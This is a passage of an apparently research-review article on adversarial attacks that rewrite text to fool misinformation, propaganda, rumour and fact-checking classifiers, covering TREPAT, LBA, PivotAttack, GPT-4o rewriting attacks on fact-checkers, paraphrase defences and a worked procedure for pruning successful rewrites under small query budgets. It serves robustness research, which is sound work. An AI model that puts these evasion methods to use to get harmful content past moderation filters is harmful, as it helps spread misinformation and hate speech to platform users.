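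| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.254 | 0.304 | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.207 |

No model was best at everything, and size made little difference. The smallest model did best on rumours and news and had the highest mean, narrowly ahead of the largest. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma was the weakest, although the researchers had developed their instructions on an earlier Gemma of the same size. They chose OLMo for the remaining tests because its developers are more open about how they built it. All the models are small, so the comparison doesn't show whether a much larger one would write better attacks.

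The choice of instruction also had a modest effect. The most successful instructions moved a text away from its original style. Asking for less formal wording worked best on newspaper sentences, encyclopaedia-based claims and news articles. Compared with the plain request to rephrase, it raised the score from 0.242 to 0.263 on propaganda and from 0.142 to 0.178 on news. Asking for more formal wording worked best on Twitter threads, which are informal to begin with, and raised the score from 0.131 to 0.149. Semantic similarity mostly changed by no more than about one percentage point. The pattern of style changes fits the earlier evidence that classifiers learn habits of style.

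The researchers seem to have made these choices using TREPAT-full. The development scores for the chosen instructions are close to TREPAT-full's scores in the main test and often far from TREPAT-simple's. On news, for example, the development score was 0.178, while the main test scores were 0.157 for TREPAT-full and 0.266 for TREPAT-simple. The settings may therefore suit the edits slightly better than the whole rewrites.

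### Results against BERT

The next table compares how the two versions perform against the BERT classifiers. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is success multiplied by semantic similarity, without the character term of the BODEGA score.

| Task | Version | Success | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Queries per text | BODEGA score | Without character term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
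| Propaganda | Full | 38.7% | 0.712 | 0.816 | 27.9 | 0.231 | 0.276 |
| Propaganda | Simple | 56.3% | 0.537 | 0.462 | 25.9 | 0.156 | 0.302 |
| Fact checking | Full | 44.4% | 0.818 | 0.917 | 33.6 | 0.335 | 0.363 |
| Fact checking | Simple | 64.4% | 0.732 | 0.779 | 25.3 | 0.378 | 0.472 |
| Rumours | Full | 14.2% | 0.870 | 0.941 | 45.4 | 0.118 | 0.124 |
| Rumours | Simple | 17.1% | 0.695 | 0.745 | 44.5 | 0.099 | 0.119 |
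| Partisan news | Full | 18.5% | 0.936 | 0.992 | 44.2 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| Partisan news | Simple | 30.0% | 0.901 | 0.977 | 38.2 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

In all 16 combinations of task and victim classifier, whole rewrites (TREPAT-simple) changed more decisions with fewer queries, while small edits (TREPAT-full) stayed closer to the original by both measures of similarity. On average, TREPAT-simple succeeded on 46% of texts and TREPAT-full on 31%.

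Against all four victim classifiers, TREPAT-full had the higher BODEGA score on propaganda, and TREPAT-simple had the higher score on fact checking and news. On rumours, TREPAT-full scored higher against BERT and both Gemma models but slightly lower against the BiLSTM (0.175 compared with 0.184). One passage in the paper has TREPAT-simple with the best rumour scores, which doesn't match the paper's tables.

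The similarity figures for the two versions come from different sets of texts, because BODEGA averages similarity over successful attacks only. On propaganda, TREPAT-simple fooled BERT on 234 of the 416 sentences and TREPAT-full on 161. The additional successes may well be on sentences that need a larger change to fool BERT. Comparing only the sentences on which both versions succeeded could therefore narrow the gap in similarity.

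TREPAT-full also seems to run out of edits to try on short texts. Against BERT, it failed on 61.3% of the propaganda sentences. If every failed attack had used all 50 queries, the failures alone would have brought the average to 0.613 × 50 = 30.7 queries per text. The reported average is 27.9, so some failed attacks must have ended early. The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for the other three victims. The language model probably stopped supplying usable edits, since the size limits are strictest for one-sentence texts. A bigger query budget would not have helped in those cases.

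### How much depends on the character term

As expected, the character term penalizes whole rewrites of single sentences the most. On propaganda, successful rewrites had an average character similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for the rewritten sentence about food prices.

Leaving the term out is a fair test because neither version of TREPAT tries to maximise the BODEGA score during an attack. The search follows the classifier's probability, so a different scoring rule would not have changed the outputs. The calculation is exact apart from rounding, because the semantic average covers only successes and multiplying it by the success rate gives the average over all texts.

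Without the term, TREPAT-simple overtakes TREPAT-full on propaganda, by 0.302 to 0.276, and extends its lead on fact checking. TREPAT-full still leads on rumours, but only by 0.005, equivalent to about two perfect successes among 415 threads. Across all 16 combinations, TREPAT-simple leads in 13 without the term and in 9 with it. The advantage of edits on short texts therefore depends heavily on the term in the score that rewards small changes.

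However, the remaining score relies entirely on BLEURT to assess meaning, and BLEURT gave high scores to absurd word replacements in the InCrediblAE competition. On propaganda, TREPAT-simple changed 75% of the larger Gemma's decisions, but its successful rewrites averaged only 0.41 in semantic similarity and 0.36 in character similarity. Rewrites this different from the original may be free paraphrases, or they may have lost part of the message.

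A whole rewrite of a propaganda sentence can succeed by removing the wording that made it propaganda, in which case "no propaganda" may be the correct label. Przybyła and colleagues found that language models replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. TREPAT-full's size filters remove most of these euphemisms. TREPAT-simple doesn't split its rewrites into edits, so the filters presumably don't apply and the softened sentences go straight to the classifier.

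A more useful comparison would count only the successes that human readers accept as paraphrases. Nobody has published that count for TREPAT-simple, but the success rates can be used to calculate what share of its successful rewrites readers would have to accept for it to match TREPAT-full. On propaganda, TREPAT-full fooled BERT on 161 sentences and TREPAT-simple on 234. If readers accepted all of TREPAT-full's examples, TREPAT-simple would match it if they accepted 161/234, or 69%, of its own. The share is also 69% for fact checking, 83% for rumours and 62% for news. If readers rejected some of TREPAT-full's examples, these shares would fall in proportion.

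Whole rewrites seem likely to reach these shares for fact checking and news, where TREPAT-simple's semantic similarity was only 0.09 and 0.04 lower. This is much less clear for propaganda and rumours, where the gap was about 0.18.

### Why whole rewrites do better on articles

In this experiment, a "whole rewrite" of a news article changes only a small part of it. TREPAT cuts long texts into fragments before rewriting them, and TREPAT-simple's character similarity of 0.977 on articles means that over 97% of the text stayed the same. In an article of 4,000 characters, the other 2.3% is about 90 characters, or roughly one short sentence. TREPAT-simple therefore appears to reword only one fragment of an article, or perhaps two. By the same calculation, TREPAT-full's successful edits changed about 32 characters.

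For articles, the comparison is between rewording part of a sentence and rewording all of it. Both changes are too small for the character term to matter, so the score depends on the success rate.

Whole rewrites probably have an advantage under a limit of 50 queries because each query tests several edits together. An average article has about 29 sentences, and five rewrites of each would yield over 700 edits, as estimated in the previous section. An attacker who tests these edits one at a time can cover about 7% of them in 50 queries. There are only 145 whole rewrites, so 50 queries can test about a third of them. If each rewrite contains about five edits, the attacker has tried about 250 edits, but without learning which of them affected the classifier's output.

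Testing whole rewrites works as long as the edits in a rewrite do not cancel out each other's effect on the classifier. It can also find pairs of edits that only work together, which TREPAT-full will rarely find in an article. A successful rewrite will usually contain unnecessary changes.

An attacker could combine the two methods by first searching for a whole rewrite that changes the decision, then using the remaining queries to undo its edits one by one. The attacker would keep each reversal that leaves the new decision in place. TREPAT-simple used an average of 38.2 queries on articles, including failed attacks, so many of its successes would leave some queries for this. The paper does not test this combination.

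### Word replacement under the same limit

Przybyła and colleagues compared TREPAT with three attacks that replace single words. BERT-ATTACK first ranks the words of a text by importance, which takes one query per word, and then tries replacements. F-BERT-ATTACK, the researchers' own variation, puts the words in random order, so it can try a replacement with its first query. They ran BeamAttack with the smallest settings its developers had considered, including a beam of ten and ten candidates per word. The table averages the published BODEGA scores for 50 queries over the four victim classifiers.

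| Attack | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | Partisan news | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.137 |
| F-BERT-ATTACK | 0.267 | 0.152 | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.148 |
| BeamAttack | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.077 |
| TREPAT-simple | 0.173 | 0.374 | 0.137 | 0.266 | 0.238 |
| TREPAT-full | 0.281 | 0.319 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.226 |

A version of TREPAT had the best score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was propaganda against the larger Gemma, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.250 and TREPAT-full 0.238. The two tied at 0.231 on propaganda against BERT. BERT-ATTACK still has about half its queries left after ranking the words in a 24-word sentence, so the limit hurts it less on propaganda than on the other tasks.

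On news articles, BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack scored zero against every victim classifier. The average article has 709 words, so an attack that starts by ranking the words runs out of queries before trying any replacements. These zeros show that the attacks were designed for unlimited queries, but they don't measure how well the classifiers would resist replaced words.

F-BERT-ATTACK replaces words in random order instead of ranking them first. On long articles, this can work about as well as searching over a language model's edits, as TREPAT does. F-BERT-ATTACK's success rate on articles was 11% against BERT, 15% against the BiLSTM, 28% against the smaller Gemma and 20% against the larger one. Against the smaller Gemma, TREPAT-simple succeeded 23% of the time and TREPAT-full 15%. F-BERT-ATTACK also had a higher BODEGA score than TREPAT-full against both Gemma models.

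F-BERT-ATTACK scored lower than its success rate would suggest because its semantic similarity on articles, measured with BLEURT, was only about 0.67. This is odd, since its character similarity was above 0.99, and replacing a few words could hardly lower the average over some 29 sentences that much. Perhaps the attack also changed the spacing or line breaks, so that BODEGA no longer matched sentences correctly.

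On short texts, the ranking is worth its cost. In fact checking against BERT, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 31% of texts and F-BERT-ATTACK on 17%.

The researchers also repeated the test with budgets of 10, 100 and 250 queries. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the word-replacement attacks from 10 to 100 queries, the range the researchers consider realistic for a social network. Methods built for unlimited queries, particularly BeamAttack, showed an advantage only at 250.

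The lengths of the texts may explain this, assuming that BeamAttack also uses one query per word for ranking. In a propaganda sentence of 24 words, ranking leaves 26 queries from a budget of 50. Testing ten candidates for the first word leaves 16. The second word could take up to 100, because the attack tries ten candidates in each of ten variants. A budget of 250 is enough to finish the third word and start on the fourth. In fact checking, where texts average 41 words, a budget of 50 doesn't cover both the ranking and the first word's candidates, while 250 allows almost three words. For an average thread or article, even 250 queries would not cover the ranking, so BeamAttack's gains presumably come from the two tasks with short texts.

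Przybyła and colleagues concede that they adapted BERT-ATTACK to the small budget but made no equally obvious change to BeamAttack, which better tuning might improve. Some of TREPAT's lead may therefore reflect differences in how well each method was tuned.

### Larger victims

The paper concludes that classifiers based on larger language models are not necessarily more robust than BERT. In its tables, both Gemma classifiers were easier to fool than BERT on propaganda and rumours but harder to fool on fact checking and news, whichever version of TREPAT attacked them. The difference was largest for whole rewrites of propaganda, which succeeded 56% of the time against BERT and about 75% of the time against the larger Gemma.

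In the original BODEGA tests, which had no query limit, Przybyła and colleagues found that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. The 50-query limit may explain part of the difference on articles, since an attacker with few queries can try changes to only a small part of a long text. The BiLSTM, the smallest of the four models, was the easiest to fool in most comparisons.

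### What human judges preferred

Automatic similarity had proved unreliable in the InCrediblAE competition, so Przybyła and colleagues asked two linguists to compare 350 pairs of adversarial examples. One example in each pair came from TREPAT, apparently the full version, and the other from the word-replacement attack that had scored best for that task and victim. The linguists saw the original and both altered versions, with changes highlighted, but did not know which attack had produced which. They chose the one that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural. They could answer "both" or "neither", but the instructions encouraged them to choose even if the difference was small.

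The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT when they made a clear choice.

| Task | Pairs | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Partisan news | 44 | 75.0% | 59.4% |

TREPAT preserved meaning better in every task. On news, the alternative was always F-BERT-ATTACK, so its semantic score may have been suspiciously low. But the judges also thought F-BERT-ATTACK changed the meaning more.

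The judges were almost evenly divided on naturalness for propaganda and rumours, and the news sample is too small to distinguish 59% from an even split. For fact checking, they preferred the word replacements, probably partly because TREPAT's examples sometimes repeated words or whole phrases, as in the sentence about Colin Kaepernick.

The two linguists judged some of the pairs independently. When both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. They would agree about half the time by guessing, so the naturalness ratings in particular are only a rough guide.

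The published examples show why word replacement did worse on meaning. TREPAT changed "we failed to recall that they know nothing at all about catholicism" to "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism", while BERT-ATTACK changed "know" to "knows", which keeps the sense but breaks the grammar. In a sentence about the *Guardian*, BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper's name with "forward".

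Fact checking shows the difference more clearly. In one text, the evidence says that the film *The Disaster Artist* premiered in March 2017, and the claim is that the film is eight years old. BERT-ATTACK changed the claim to "1 years old", which may change the correct verdict. TREPAT left the claim alone and inserted the clumsy phrase "movie debut" into the evidence. That preserves the meaning better, but only an attacker who can edit the evidence could do it. Similarly, one of the propaganda texts says that Sleipnir, a horse in Norse mythology, has eight legs. BERT-ATTACK changed the number to six, while TREPAT kept the number and wrote "eight hooves!"

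These judgements are relative, so judges who preferred TREPAT's version did not necessarily think it preserved the meaning. The word-replacement attacks were also a weak baseline, since similar attacks in InCrediblAE had rarely preserved the meaning. The comparison left out the many long texts on which only TREPAT succeeded, because it included a text only if both attacks had fooled the classifier.

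Above all, the linguists did not compare TREPAT-full with TREPAT-simple. Their judgments are evidence that edits taken from a language model's rewrites preserve meaning better than single-word replacements, but the study uses only automatic scores to compare how well those edits and the rewrites they came from preserve meaning.

### Limits of the experiment and later work

TREPAT needs score feedback, but its two versions probably depend on it to different degrees. TREPAT-full uses the classifier's probabilities to decide which edits to keep and combine. An attacker who submits separate whole rewrites and stops at the first success needs only the classifier's decision. Przybyła and colleagues didn't test this difference, but it would make whole rewrites relatively more useful to an outside attacker.

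The limit of 50 queries also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one text to the next. The researchers acknowledge that a persistent attacker could use a history of attempts, as their own XARELLO does, but point out that this might not work if the platform often updates its classifier.

All of the experiments used simulated filters and English texts. The researchers argue that testing real platforms with prohibited content would be illegal in most countries and could spread misinformation if an attack succeeded.

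The direct comparison of small edits with whole rewrites comes from this study alone, and as of October 2026 it seems no one has published a replication. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Final article published at EMNLP 2025* (2025) describes the TREPAT paper as the final result of the project behind it.

Other researchers have used TREPAT to test defences. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran it and three other attacks on a BERT rumour detector. TREPAT succeeded 43.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. Misspelling words succeeded 56.9% of the time, replacing them with synonyms 58.3%, and targeting the features most important to the classifier 75.0%. TREPAT's rate was still three times its 14.2% in the original rumour test, but the texts here were single tweets averaging 21 words rather than threads of 320 words.

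Chai and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model paraphrases each incoming text several times, the classifier scores the paraphrases, and the average score determines the label. TREPAT was the weakest attack on the undefended classifier, but the defence reduced its success rate the least, by a relative 46% to 23.3%, compared with relative reductions of 57% to 72% for the other three attacks. This may be because rewording easily removes misspellings and odd synonyms, and text that already reads like a paraphrase has fewer of these flaws. The study did not include TREPAT-simple, so its results don't show whether whole rewrites would hold up even better.

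More recent work has moved towards whole rewrites. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite political claims and attack four fact-checking systems that look up evidence. They allowed only ten queries per claim, and each query returned only a label. Their best method succeeded on 20%, 30% and 40% of claims against three modern systems, and on 97% against an older one that relies on matching keywords. When the rewriting model did not revise its instructions after failures, success against the modern systems was still between 15% and 36%.

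These results support the idea that whole rewrites can work with very few queries and without scores. But Bethany and colleagues did not test TREPAT or any other method based on splitting rewrites. The word-replacement attacks they tested succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the modern systems. Those attacks had to work on a substitute classifier instead of the real target, so the gap cannot be attributed to the size of the changes alone.

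Their rewrites also changed much of the text. Successful ones against the three modern systems were 148 to 159 characters long on average, compared with 103 for the originals, and differed from them by 83 to 86 character operations. That corresponds to a character similarity of roughly 0.45, about the same as TREPAT-simple's on propaganda. Automatic checks, including one by GPT-4o itself, confirmed that each rewrite kept the meaning, but no human judged the successful attacks. The rewrites often added words such as "might" and "reportedly", which can weaken a definite claim.

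## Attacks that see only the classifier's decision

Without scores, TREPAT's beam search cannot rank the variants that fail to change the classifier's decision, so it could only choose among them at random. Suppose the sentence about food prices changes class only if an attacker replaces both "rise of" and "discontent". An attacker who sees scores can test the three edits separately and will probably find that these two lower the probability most. If the attacker sees only labels, all three tests return the same label, which gives no reason to try one pair of edits before another.

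A label also carries little information when it is predictable. If half the variants change the decision, each query yields one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. If only one in a hundred does, a query yields 0.08 bits on average. Small edits to a text classified with high confidence mostly fail, so an attacker who sees only labels learns more from variants whose outcome is uncertain. The attacker can start from a heavily changed text that is already misclassified and reduce the changes, or submit whole rewrites that change enough to have a reasonable chance of success.

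### Starting from a text that already fools the classifier

Most label-only attacks on words first find any version that changes the decision, however clumsy, and then improve it, as *LimeAttack* (2023) explains. A typical attack has three steps:

1. Replace random words with random synonyms until the decision changes.
2. Put original words back wherever the decision stays changed without the replacement.
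3. Look for better synonyms for the words that are still different.

The methods differ mainly in the third step. The first such attack used a genetic algorithm that kept a large pool of candidates, which wasted many queries according to *HQA-Attack* (2024). TextHoaxer represents words as vectors and estimates the direction in which to move each one. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) records which replacements changed the label and uses that record to estimate each word's importance.

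*LimeAttack* criticises this approach because reducing the changes takes many queries and the result depends on the random start, so it works directly from the original text. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and estimates a substitute for the missing score. It makes copies of the text with random words blanked out and counts how often the classifier's decision stays the same. If the decision stays the same in 8 of 10 copies that keep the word "great", the estimate for "great" is 0.8. The attack adds to the set of words it keeps until the estimate for the set passes a threshold, then replaces those words with synonyms. In a film review containing the phrase "one great character interaction", it first chose "great" and then added "character".

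Each copy uses one query, so a precise estimate takes many queries. If all ten copies keep their label, an attacker using PivotAttack's formula with an error rate of 10% can conclude only that the true share of copies that keep their label is above 0.1^(1/10), or 79%. To save queries, the attack repeats the test mainly for sets whose ranking is still uncertain.

PivotAttack looks for words that are enough to keep a decision in place, but changing those words does not always change the decision. If a review contains two words of praise and either is enough for a positive label, PivotAttack may choose one of them, and replacing it will not change the label while the other remains. The attack moves on to other words if it has queries left. Liang and colleagues report that it beat seven earlier label-only attacks with a budget of 100 queries.

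### LBA

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, keep the random start but change the search that follows. They object that earlier methods settle one word at a time and never return to it, which is the weakness of greedy search. Their attack, whose name is short for Low-query Budget hard-label Attack, works as follows:

1. It replaces random words with synonyms until the decision changes, then puts some of the original words back.
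2. It picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym.
3. It estimates how promising the new version is from what it already knows, and usually discards a poor one without submitting it.
4. It submits the remaining versions. If one fools the classifier, LBA updates its record of useful positions and tries to restore more of the original words.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the best version that fooled the classifier.

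The third step saves queries. LBA scores a version x′ of the original text x by multiplying two terms:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

Q measures quality as a weighted sum of similarity to the original (0.25), the reduction in changed words since the random start (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The published perplexity term rises with perplexity, which would reward unnatural text, so its sign is probably a misprint.

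A depends on the record of the position j that LBA has just changed:

A(x′) = e^f(j) / (e^f(1) + … + e^f(n))

Here f(j) is the number of times position j has appeared among the changes that fooled the classifier, and n is the number of words. A position with two such successes has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a position with none, and a position with six has about 400 times the weight. A few early successes can therefore largely determine which proposals LBA submits.

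LBA compares the new version's score with the current one's, after a correction for similarity. It is more likely to accept a version with a higher score, but sometimes accepts a lower-scoring one to avoid getting stuck. This rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to compute directly. On short film reviews, 28.8% of the versions that LBA accepted fooled the classifier, compared with 21.8% when Guo and colleagues removed the record of positions.

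They set three budgets for each dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler typically needs. The table shows the results against BERT with the smallest budget. TextHoaxer was the best of the earlier label-only attacks at this budget. Similarity is the cosine similarity between sentence vectors.

| Texts (average length) | Queries | Success, all label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA / TextHoaxer | Similarity, LBA / TextHoaxer | Success, TextFooler with scores |
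|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20 words) | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% / 21.6% | 0.85 / 0.79 | 13.7% |
| News topics (43 words) | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% / 25.4% | 0.85 / 0.79 | 16.1% |
| Yelp reviews (152 words) | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% / 17.2% | 0.93 / 0.86 | 32.2% |
| IMDB film reviews (215 words) | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% / 14.1% | 0.97 / 0.90 | 40.3% |

The label-only attacks all have the same success rate because Guo and colleagues gave them the same random start, and an attack has already succeeded once that start changes the classifier's decision. LBA's advantage is the quality of its adversarial examples. This advantage is largest on long texts and shrinks as the query budget grows. With 150 queries per short film review, LBA and HQA-Attack, by then the best of the others, both had a similarity of 0.874.

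The label-only attacks succeeded far more often than TextFooler, even though TextFooler could see the scores. Scores may still be useful, because the attacks also differ in how they search. TextFooler first uses queries to rank the words and then changes them one at a time, so it often runs out of queries before the decision changes, while the random start changes many words at once. On IMDB, TextFooler's successful examples changed only 3.1% of the words, a smaller share than LBA's.

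Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models, again with the smallest budgets:

| Victim | Short film reviews: success | Words changed | Similarity | Yelp reviews: success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 89.6% | 14.9% | 0.83 | 63.1% | 12.9% | 0.88 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 96.6% | 11.4% | 0.87 | 74.7% | 9.8% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 0.79 | 50.7% | 22.3% | 0.77 |

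GPT-4o was the hardest to fool and required changes to about one word in five. The paper calls this victim GPT-4o, but the version it lists is the smaller GPT-4o mini. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about newer models.

Replacing a fifth of the words in a text with synonyms can easily produce nonsense. In one restaurant review, LBA fooled Llama 2 by replacing "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks", and "prompt" with "expeditious". Guo and colleagues present this edited review as an example of good similarity and fluency.

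Their checks on meaning gave mixed results. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered texts from each film-review dataset and were right on 90.6% of LBA's long reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. The paper doesn't report how they did on the unaltered reviews, so we can't tell how much of the error the attack caused. GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of the original short reviews and 66.2% of LBA's versions. It also rated only 38% of those versions as fully understandable. However, GPT-4o is vulnerable to these attacks too, so it may have mislabelled some reviews that a person would still read correctly.

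### Whole rewrites with ten queries

Bethany and colleagues rewrote whole claims to attack fact-checking systems that search for evidence on a claim and then compare the claim with that evidence. The attacker sees only the final verdict and cannot tell which step went wrong.

The attack uses GPT-4o in two roles. One model rewrites the claim, automatic checks test whether the rewrite is acceptable, and the target system judges it. If the rewrite fails, a second model uses the results so far to revise the first model's instructions. The attack allows up to ten attempts per claim, with one query each. After the fifth attempt, it gradually raises a setting that makes the rewriting model's output more varied.

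The published algorithm submits every rewrite to the target, even one that has already failed the checks on meaning. An attacker could save queries by submitting only the rewrites that pass those checks.

The test used 500 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025), an earlier version of the study with the same results, explains that the success rates cover only claims the target had judged correctly before the attack. In the version shown here, the second model saw all previous attempts.

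| Target | How it finds evidence | Accuracy before the attack | Success without the second model | Success with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Live web search | 86.20% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | Google search, then a large open model | 71.20% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | Google search by a language-model agent | 82.40% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster (older system) | Matching of words | 61.00% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

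Most of the successes came from the rewriting itself. Revising the instructions added 10.2 percentage points against ICL, 5.4 against Perplexity, 4.4 against Verifact and 2.0 against ClaimBuster. The gain against Perplexity was about half the gain against ICL, although Perplexity was more robust, which contradicts Bethany and colleagues' claim that revision helped most against the most robust targets. The full attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts. It cost about $0.30 to $0.50 and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim.

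The targets were not very accurate even before the attack. About 85% of the claims in the full collection are false, so a system that always answered "false" would be about as accurate as Perplexity and more accurate than the other three. Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool, although Bethany and colleagues associate higher accuracy with greater resistance to the attack.

The 97% success rate for ClaimBuster may include rewritten false claims that the system never called true. ClaimBuster often replied that it did not have enough information, and Bethany and colleagues counted this as a wrong answer. *CAMOUFLAGE* reports an average success rate of 46.92% across the four systems, but without ClaimBuster the average is 30.2%.

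### The comparison with word-level attacks

The word- and character-level attacks that succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against the modern systems were at a disadvantage. They need probabilities, so they had to work through a substitute, a RoBERTa classifier that Bethany and colleagues had trained on an older collection of political claims. The attacks could query the substitute without limit, but each had only ten queries to test its results on the real target. The substitute does not look up evidence, so a change that fools it may not affect a system that does.

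Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, but they argue that rewriting explains most of the gap, citing the version without the second model. That version also queried the real target directly, so it cannot separate the benefit of whole rewrites from the benefit of direct access. It does show that the attack depends little on revising the instructions. The study did not include a label-only word attack such as LBA, which would have been a better comparison because it can also work directly on the target.

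Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested a similar approach on chat models acting as classifiers, with up to eight rounds of feedback. In the simpler version, one model keeps rewriting the text after hearing whether it fooled the target and whether it stayed similar enough. In the other, separate models suggest why the target chose its label and write new instructions. Against GPT-4o, the two versions had these success rates:

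| Task | Simple version | Version with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Spam, second dataset | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Political fake news | 63.1% | 65.5% |

The extra models made a large difference only for spam text messages. Elsewhere they added five points or less, and they raised the average cost per text from 1.5 to 7 cents. Repeated rewriting accounted for most of the attack's success, as in Bethany and colleagues' study.

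### How the studies checked meaning

A rewrite in Bethany and colleagues' study had to pass four automatic checks. The first two used separate language models to measure its similarity to the original, with minimum scores of 0.61 and 0.77. The third used GPT-4o to check whether the central claim was the same, and the fourth used the smaller GPT-4o mini to check whether the text read well.

Bethany and Chiang chose the two similarity thresholds using 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims that three graduate students had rated. The students agreed perfectly on whether the text was coherent. Their agreement on meaning was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Bethany and Chiang report that the four checks together accepted none of the pairs that the students had rejected. But they chose the thresholds to achieve this on the same 200 pairs, so the checks may be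 less accurate on new rewrites. The students were also told to accept differences in the level of detail, which can matter when the task is to judge whether a claim is true.

The students rated rewrites from various stages of the attack. The successful ones may contain more errors, because a rewrite that changes the claim is more likely to get a different verdict. For instance, if a rewrite adds "reportedly" to a claim that something happened, a system could reasonably label it true even if the event never took place.

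Sultana and colleagues found such problems in their own examples. Rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and spam often lost its links and phone numbers. The rewriting model sometimes added an invented scenario to fake news, and the similarity-checking model still gave the result a high score. The Llama model used in some tests gave high similarity scores to short fragments of the original. The 97% success rate on hate speech probably includes many texts that are no longer hate speech.

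### Weak points in the pipeline and a defence

The successful rewrites were longer, more cautious and harder to read than the original political claims, and had a different sentence structure. Bethany and colleagues suggest that the extra words, hedging and new structure may make it harder to find relevant evidence, especially for a system that matches words. Complex wording may also cause trouble later in the pipeline, when the system compares the claim with evidence written in plainer language.

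This explanation fits the results for ClaimBuster, but the study measured only the finished rewrites and the final verdicts. It did not test one kind of change at a time or check which evidence the systems retrieved. Language models also tend to write longer and more formal sentences when rephrasing, so some of these features may not have helped the rewrites succeed.

As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify each rewritten claim before the fact-checking system saw it. The results were:

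| Target | Success before the defence | Success after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65.18% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 48.50% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 47.73% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 39.93% |

The paper doesn't report how much computation the defence requires or how it affects ordinary claims. The defence needs at least one extra language model call per claim, and a simplifier that removes a necessary qualification could turn a true claim into a false one.

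*CAMOUFLAGE* tested the simplification defence on rewrites that had already fooled the undefended systems, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. Someone attacking a defended system would get feedback on the simplified text and could keep looking for a rewrite that still works after simplification. Some of the benefit may also have come from rewording alone, because a rewrite that barely fooled a system could easily fail after any further change. A comparison with ordinary paraphrasing would show how much simplification itself contributes.

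Sultana and colleagues tested ordinary paraphrasing as a defence. Against the version of the attack with separate models, paraphrasing restored GPT-4o's correct label for 22% to 25% of the successful spam examples, but only about 2% of the hate speech and 1% of the toxic comments. They explain that language models tend to tone down offensive text when they paraphrase it. Paraphrasing also could not have brought back any offensive content that the attack had already removed.

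### Pruning a successful rewrite

An attacker who sees only labels can prune a successful whole rewrite by undoing its atomic edits one at a time. Each reversal takes one query, and the attacker restores the edit only if the classifier goes back to its original decision.

In this invented example, a successful rewrite contains six non-overlapping edits, and the decision changes only when edits 2 and 5 are both applied.

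| Edit undone | Edits in the submitted version | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Changed | Leave out edit 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Original | Put edit 2 back |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | Changed | Leave out edit 3 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6 | Changed | Leave out edit 4 |
| 5 | 2, 6 | Original | Put edit 5 back |
| 6 | 2, 5 | Changed | Leave out edit 6 |

The attacker uses six queries to reduce the rewrite to two edits. Adding edits to the original without scores could take 21 queries, because the attacker would have to try six single edits and up to 15 pairs. If the third whole rewrite had been the first to succeed, the attacker would need three queries to find it and six to prune it, which is within the budget of ten that Bethany and colleagues allowed.

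One pass is enough if adding an edit never cancels the effect of the others. In the example, edits 3, 4, 5 and 6 failed together, so under this condition edit 5 would also fail alone. Real classifiers may not meet the condition, and a second pass could find another unnecessary edit. Each pass takes at most one query per remaining edit.

The result also depends on the order in which edits are undone. If edit 1 alone would also have been enough, the pass above would still remove it first and end with edits 2 and 5, missing the version with a single edit. An attacker could use a similarity model, which requires no queries to the classifier, to find the edits that damage the meaning most and try undoing those first. But pruning can't repair a rewrite that succeeds because it changes the meaning, since that change has to stay. Undoing an edit can also break the grammar if another edit depends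 on it.

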